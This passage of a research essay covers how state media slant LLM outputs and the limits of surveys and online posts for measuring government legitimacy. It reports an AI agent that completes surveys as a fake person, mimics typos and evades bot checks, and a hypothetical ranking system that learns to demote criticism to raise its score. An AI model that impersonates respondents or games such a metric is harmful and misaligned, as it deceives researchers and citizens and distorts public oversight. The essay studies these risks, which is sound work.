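The errors described so far come from gaps or imbalances in the training text. Governments can also influence that text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies of how this happens, five of them about China.

They began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches approved political content. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training LLMs, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending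 on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of them in the training data.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers gave models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The phrases from the articles were probably in the training data.

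In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on different sets of Chinese documents and compared its answers with those of the original. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also moved the answers in this direction, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country.

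This shows that such text can cause a shift, but it probably doesn't show how large the shift is in commercial models. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese, and the new articles came at the end of its training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that recently added documents tend to have more influence.

The fourth study compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read both answers in the same language, without knowing which was which, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question in 75.3% of pairs, but only about half the time when the question wasn't about China. With an LLM as the judge, the figure was higher for larger models, at 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same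 pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Poland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's media, the more often the model's answer in that language was more favourable to those in power than its answer in English.

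This last result is a correlation. People in countries with controlled media may sincerely think better of their governments, which would make text in their languages more favourable even without state scripts. The Chinese experiment makes sincere opinion less likely to explain everything, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But it doesn't show how much of the difference in the other 37 countries comes from media control. The measure also records only which of two answers is more favourable, so a model whose answers were only slightly warmer every time would score 100%.

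### The replication on newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper were old when it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated its main tests on newer ones. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language, now including China. Every newer model was still more favourable about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages, so comparing its Chinese and English answers would understate its slant.

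*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the team's companion website, lists nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original study kept refusals in the comparison, but the page explains that the replication removed every question that a model refused in either language. This affected models unevenly, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may give a misleading picture of its slant. The old and new figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but refusals probably do not explain the pattern, because it is so consistent across models.

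### From describing a government to estimating belief in it

Waight and colleagues measured how models describe governments, but did not ask the models what share of the public trusts a government. A model might praise a parliament and still report correctly that few citizens trust it. But both answers depend on the same training text, so it is worth testing whether the slant in the descriptions carries over to the estimates of public trust.

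A researcher could test whether the language of a question changes the answer by asking several models, in Chinese and in English, what percentage of adults in China trust the courts, and then doing the same for other countries and languages. Asking for a percentage makes contradictions easier to detect than asking for a description of the government, because two descriptions can differ in tone without either being false. If a model answers 85% in one language and 60% in the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the researcher can know this without a survey. The researcher could also ask about nonpolitical subjects, such as the share of adults who own a bicycle, to check whether the model gives higher numbers in one language whatever the topic.

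A model's estimates could agree across languages and still be wrong. A model that has memorized a published survey may repeat its figure in every language, and the list experiments in China suggest that some people who tell pollsters they trust the government may be hiding their real views. The model would look almost perfectly accurate when compared with that survey, even if many respondents had been afraid to answer honestly.

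## Whether surveys can be dispensed with

When people answer a survey dishonestly out of fear, its results are a poor standard for judging other methods. One could even argue for dropping surveys altogether, and the argument is fairly strong.

Surveys are slow, and some governments don't allow independent polls at all. Even in open countries, few people answer. In a poll by Pew Research Center (2026), 87% of the panel members it sampled took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel. If people who reject the state's authority are less willing to answer, a survey sample is unrepresentative, as a collection of posts can be. For example, if people who accept the government are twice as likely to answer as those who reject it, a survey will show 60% acceptance when the true figure is 43%.

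Pollsters also influence the answers they get by choosing the subject, the wording and the options, whereas people who post about a court have raised the subject themselves, in their own words. After a surprise ruling, researchers can no longer interview people as they saw the court the day before, but they can still read what people posted then.

Even with a low response rate, surveys have one advantage over online posts. People deciding whether to open a pollster's letter usually don't know that it will lead to questions about courts, whereas everyone who posts about a court has chosen that subject. Taking part in a survey is therefore likely to be less closely linked to holding a particular belief than posting is, although the link could still be substantial when only 3% of people respond.

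### Survey respondents who aren't people

AI is another reason to distrust surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person. The agent is given an age, education, income and home state, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and imitates human typing, including typos. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Other checks use tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the agent declined 97.7% of them. When Westwood told it to favour one party, it changed its answers about the president and the candidates but still reported its original party affiliation.

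Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per answer. So few answers would have been enough because the race was so close. In a poll of 1,600 people where 60% accept a court, adding 52 fake answers in the court's favour would raise the figure only to 61%. Raising it to 70% would take more than 500.

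Researchers have also tried to estimate how many AI agents are already answering surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to see which tests humans reliably pass. Five tests worked well. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may be people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

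One expert, who knew all five tests in advance, built an agent that the tests never detected, though the expert did not try to get past one of them. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That loss would deter anyone doing it for money, but a government that wants to change a poll result doesn't need to make a profit.

A study funded by Prolific found lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping a fake account active on a platform that tracks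 identities and devices. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point is sound. Zhang and colleagues' figure for Prolific also wasn't clearly higher than their figure for verified humans.

The risk depends mostly on how a survey recruits people. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, often under several names. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains that its panel starts from randomly selected home addresses, so nobody can volunteer or hold two accounts. It estimates that a cheat could earn about $22 a month from Pew's panel, compared with a hypothetical $30,000 from running bots on opt-in surveys. Westwood also thinks address-based samples are probably immune.

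People can fake survey answers too. Data from the polling company YouGov seemed to show that monthly church attendance in England and Wales had risen from 8% of people in 2018 to 12% in 2024. The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, found no revival among young adults. Pew Research Center reported that 8% of 18- to 34-year-olds in that survey were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The Bible Society withdrew its report on the YouGov data in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). According to Pew, respondents who don't take a survey seriously tend to answer "yes" or "approve", so they would probably make a court look more legitimate than it is.

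All this is a reason to pay for careful recruitment, but not a reason to prefer posts to surveys. An AI agent that can answer a questionnaire can also write posts, and opening a social media account is far easier than getting onto an address-based panel.

### Two countries with the same posts

The main argument against relying on text alone uses two invented countries, each with 10,000 adults, where everyone who posts does so once and censors remove half of all critical posts. The argument does not depend on how well a program reads the posts.

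| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who accept the government | 6,000 (60%) | 4,286 (43%) |
| Share of accepters who post | 5% | 7% |
| Share of rejecters who post | 10% | 7% |
| Supportive posts | 300 | 300 |
| Critical posts before censorship | 400 | 400 |
| Critical posts after censorship | 200 | 200 |
| Supportive share of visible posts | 60% | 60% |

The posts in the two countries could be identical word for word. A program that labelled every post correctly would then report 60% support in both. That figure would be 17 points too high for Country B. It would be right for Country A, but only because the censorship happens to cancel out the critics' greater readiness to speak. Even a complete archive of deleted posts wouldn't help, because the censors removed the same 200 posts in each country.

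The countries differ only in the people who wrote nothing. Country A has 5,700 silent accepters and 3,600 silent rejecters, while Country B has 3,986 and 5,314. A more accurate method of reading posts can't tell these countries apart without outside information about who posts.

### Turning one figure into a range

A researcher who doesn't know the speaking ratio may still be able to set limits on it. Rearranging the odds identity from the start of this report, with one post per person, gives

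odds of belief = odds of a supportive post / (speaking ratio × survival ratio)

In both countries, the odds of a supportive post are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The survival ratio is 2, because all supportive posts survive but only half of the critical ones do. The odds of belief are therefore 0.75 divided by the speaking ratio, which is the accepters' speaking rate divided by the rejecters'.

| What the researcher knows about the speaking ratio | Share who accept the government |
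|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 60% |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 43% to 60% |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | 27% to 60% |
| Between 0.25 and 4 | 16% to 75% |

Statisticians call this approach partial identification. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that lets each person's unknown chance of being in the sample vary between two fixed limits, then finds the lowest and highest population averages that fit the data. The paper narrows this range by assuming, for example, that the population's values are symmetrically distributed. This helps with test scores, the paper's subject, but the distribution of a yes-or-no belief has no comparable shape to use.

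A range of 43% to 60% doesn't show whether most people accept the government. To narrow a range centred on 50% to ten percentage points, the researcher would have to know the speaking ratio to within a factor of about 1.5. Ranges are more informative when the posts are one-sided. If 95% of visible posts were supportive and the speaking ratio were between 0.5 and 2, acceptance would be between 83% and 95%. That range holds only if people mean what they write, which is least likely in a country where nearly every post praises the government.

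*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) shows one way to look for the limits of inferring public opinion from online text. The researchers surveyed 218 active members of Reddit's r/politics forum to learn their political leanings, and compared these with the leanings of the news outlets that members link to in a collection of 50,000 posts.

### Could other data replace the survey?

Real countries never produce identical posts, and differences in wording may reveal how many people are holding back. Frightened people hint at things, joke about the police or mention that a friend has deleted her account, and an LLM could notice such signs. But turning them into a number would still require surveys, because researchers need examples of places where they know both the signs and the speaking ratio. The most useful examples would come from repressive countries, where surveys are least reliable. Li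 found that participation on social media depends on events, so a ratio learned in one crisis may be wrong in the next. Researchers would also have to follow individual accounts for years to see who goes quiet, which would create a list of people who had probably been scared into silence, and the police could use it.

Private messages and conversations with chatbots may be less guarded than public posts. A message to a friend has one intended reader, while a public statement addresses several audiences at once, which Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest is one reason it can differ from a survey answer. People seem to hold back in public, since only 137 of the 390 respondents in *Silence and Noise* (2026) said their posts didn't differ from their private beliefs on any topic.

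Private text would probably be more sincere, but it would still come from a selected group. Most people who use a chatbot to fill in a government form never mention whether the government has a right to rule. Researchers would also need permission, and people who trust institutions may give it more readily. Suppose 60% of a population accept the government, and 30% of accepters but only 15% of rejecters agree to share their messages. Then 75% of the people in the data accept it, even if every message is honest. Taking messages without permission would avoid this bias at first, but it is surveillance, and people would start to guard what they write once they found out.

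Behaviour seems harder to fake. A defender of text could use tax payment, obedience to court orders or protest as the outside standard and leave out the survey. But people also obey because they are afraid or because an employer deducts the tax before they are paid. If all accepters pay,

share who pay = share who accept + share who reject × rejecters' payment rate

Suppose 90% of people pay a tax, including everyone who accepts the government. If half of the rejecters also pay, 80% of the population accept the government. If three-quarters of them pay, 60% accept it, and if 85% pay, only 33% do. Using tax payment removes the need to know the speaking ratio, but it requires the rejecters' payment rate, which is just as unknown. Protest can understate rejection, because many people who reject a government stay at home until they expect others to join them. Gilley also found that turnout and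 violent protest were almost unrelated to survey views of legitimacy, which is another reason to doubt that behaviour can replace surveys.

The best behavioural evidence would be people doing something they could safely refuse to do, such as following a court's request that no one enforces. Such cases are rare, and a researcher would have to show that people knew they could refuse. Linking tax or court records to individual online accounts would be more intrusive than a survey, because people can decline an interview but can't opt out of having a tax record. Regional totals protect privacy better, but they can't show whether the people who pay their taxes are the people who accept the government.

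### A small survey with text in between

Surveys and posts have different strengths, so the obvious design uses both. A survey of 1,000 people in each of the invented countries would find acceptance close to 60% in Country A and 43% in Country B. The researcher can then divide the odds of a supportive post by the odds of acceptance, which gives 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 in Country A and 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 in Country B. This ratio combines the effects of speaking and censorship, so she doesn't need to measure them separately.

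Next month, the supportive share of posts falls to 50% in both countries, so the odds that a post is supportive are 1. If the combined ratio hasn't changed, acceptance is now 50% in Country A and 33% in Country B. The researcher has an estimate between surveys, and with enough posts she could make one for each region.

The assumption that the ratio hasn't changed becomes less safe every week. If the ratio could have risen or fallen by a factor of 1.5, acceptance in Country A could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. She therefore has to repeat the survey regularly. She also has to repeat it after any event that might change who speaks, such as a wave of arrests or a controversial ruling, because that is when the calibration is most likely to fail and when people most want a new estimate.

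Where direct answers are unsafe, she could calibrate with a list experiment, but the result would be much less precise. The Russian list experiments had a margin of error of about 10 points with 1,600 respondents. With that margin, an estimate of 60% could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the combined ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 even before any drift.

### How many interviews a model can save

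Several recent studies combine surveys with model predictions, though most of them predict answers from people's characteristics and not from their posts. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply the same logic as the correction of machine labels with hand labels. They predict an answer for each of about 3.4 million people in a large US Census Bureau survey, which records their age, education, income and so on but not their opinions. They then use the people who did answer the opinion question to correct the average error. A better model leaves smaller errors for the survey to estimate, so the survey is worth more interviews than it contains. If the predictions are well scaled and the large file is much bigger than the survey,

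effective sample size = number of interviews / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are worth about 1,110.

For 37 questions about opinions and wellbeing in the 2022 General Social Survey, conventional models trained on earlier surveys increased the effective sample size by 7.5% on average, and the best LLM increased it by 2.8%. The survey had 3,544 respondents, so the same precision would take about 250 fewer interviews with the conventional models and about 100 fewer with the LLM. Wei and Zhu point out that the method doesn't correct for nonresponse that hasn't been accounted for, so if people who reject the government refuse to be interviewed, the corrected estimate is still wrong.

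*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) includes a question for Americans about how well Supreme Court justices keep their own political views out of major decisions. This concerns procedure more than the right to decide, but it is closer to legitimacy than a question about approval. LLM-generated answers alone missed the real average rating by 20% to 63%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human answers reduced the error to between 3% and 8%.

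Adding the LLM's predictions made the 100 human answers only as informative as 101 to 103 human answers alone. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the predictions full weight instead of choosing the weight from the data, the effective sample size fell by between 24% and 62%, because poor predictions add noise. The models were small or are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But even predictions with an R² of 0.20, which would be high for many political attitudes, would reduce the number of interviews needed by only a fifth.

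Posts could in principle predict opinions better than age and income do, but most of the people a national estimate must cover have written nothing for a program to read. If 1% of adults post about a court and a program infers their beliefs perfectly, its results explain only about 1% of the variation in beliefs across the population. Posts are more useful for detecting when and where something has changed than for reducing the number of interviews.

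Another way to save money is to use a cheaper sample. *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample* (Pollard, Robbins and Griswold, 2026) compares 2,001 randomly selected Americans with 949 Twitter users who took the same survey in 2022. The Twitter users were younger, more educated and more liberal. Weighting them by demographics, political ideology and characteristics such as their use of technology reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 attitudes. This is encouraging, but the Twitter users answered survey questions, so the study doesn't show that their posts would have given the same result. The weighting also used the random sample as the standard to match.

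LLMs may help with unrepresentative samples too. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on the survey answers of German students, then used them to predict how the whole electorate had voted in 2017. The models came closer to the real vote shares than conventional methods did, but they lost this advantage when they were trained only on unemployed people, who made up 2% of the sample. The models' original training data may also have included the 2017 result, whereas it couldn't include the answers to a new question about a court.

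Researchers could instead interview only people who don't post. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026) proposes drawing the random sample only from people missing from the large dataset, so that no interview duplicates existing information. If only 1% of adults have posted about a court, this would save just one interview in a hundred compared with sampling the whole population. It also requires a list of who is already in the data, which anonymous accounts don't provide. *Population Estimation with Partial Social-Media Coverage* (2026) describes a planned test of a similar design on the roughly 1,700 candidates in Lithuania's 2024 parliamentary election, for whom an official list exists.

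Gong and colleagues make the more ambitious suggestion of relying more on LLM estimates where they are likely to be accurate and polling people where they are not. This requires knowing in advance where the model will fail, and Bang and colleagues found nothing that reliably predicted this in the models they tested. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) adds that a model's accuracy on a question doesn't necessarily show how much another human answer would improve the estimate. A question about a court's right to decide has little polling history, so it would be one of the last to hand over to a model.

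### When a system acts on what it reads

Officials in Kazakhstan already use sentiment analysis for quick feedback on policy. A government could go further and let an AI system adjust decisions based on its own estimate of public acceptance, without waiting for a survey. The system's errors would then have consequences, some of which would affect its next estimate.

The problem is worse if the same system also ranks posts or answers citizens' questions. Suppose that half of a population of 10,000 accept the government, half reject it, and a tenth of each group post. The system estimates support at 50% and starts to rank supportive posts higher because they seem less divisive. Critics see fewer people who agree with them, and each month a fifth of the critics still posting stop. Their number falls from 500 to 400, then 320, then 256. The estimate rises from 50% to 56%, 61% and 66%, although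 nobody has changed their mind. If the government takes these estimates as approval of its policies, it will keep policies that half the population may still oppose.

If a developer trains a system to increase measured acceptance, the system may learn to demote criticism even if nobody intends it to. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and demoting criticism may be an easier way to raise it than making courts faster or fairer.

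The system could also change what people believe. Someone who asks it whether the court was entitled to strike down the rent law may find its answer convincing. If enough people do, acceptance of the court will rise, and an independent survey would confirm the system's reading. But the survey alone couldn't show how much of the rise was due to the system's answers rather than the court's conduct. To find out, the operator could show a random group of users unranked posts and give them no answers about the court, and an outside body could survey them alongside everyone else. This would still require surveys, and the operator would have to agree to a test that might embarrass it.

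Even a perfect measure of what the public believes would not show that an authority is entitled to rule, because 90% of people may accept a government that persecutes the other 10%. Acceptance is especially weak evidence of entitlement if the system that measures it also writes what the government says about itself.

Some theories hold that an authority needs the consent of the people it governs, but a prediction that someone would consent isn't consent. Pew objects to replacing respondents with AI partly for this reason. Its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but that the point of polling is to ask real people (Pew Research Center). A survey doesn't give anyone a right to rule either, but its respondents know that they are expressing a view and can refuse. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of citizens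 would vote for a new constitution. If the government adopts the constitution on that basis, nobody has voted, and opponents have had no chance to change people's minds in a campaign or to ask for a recount.
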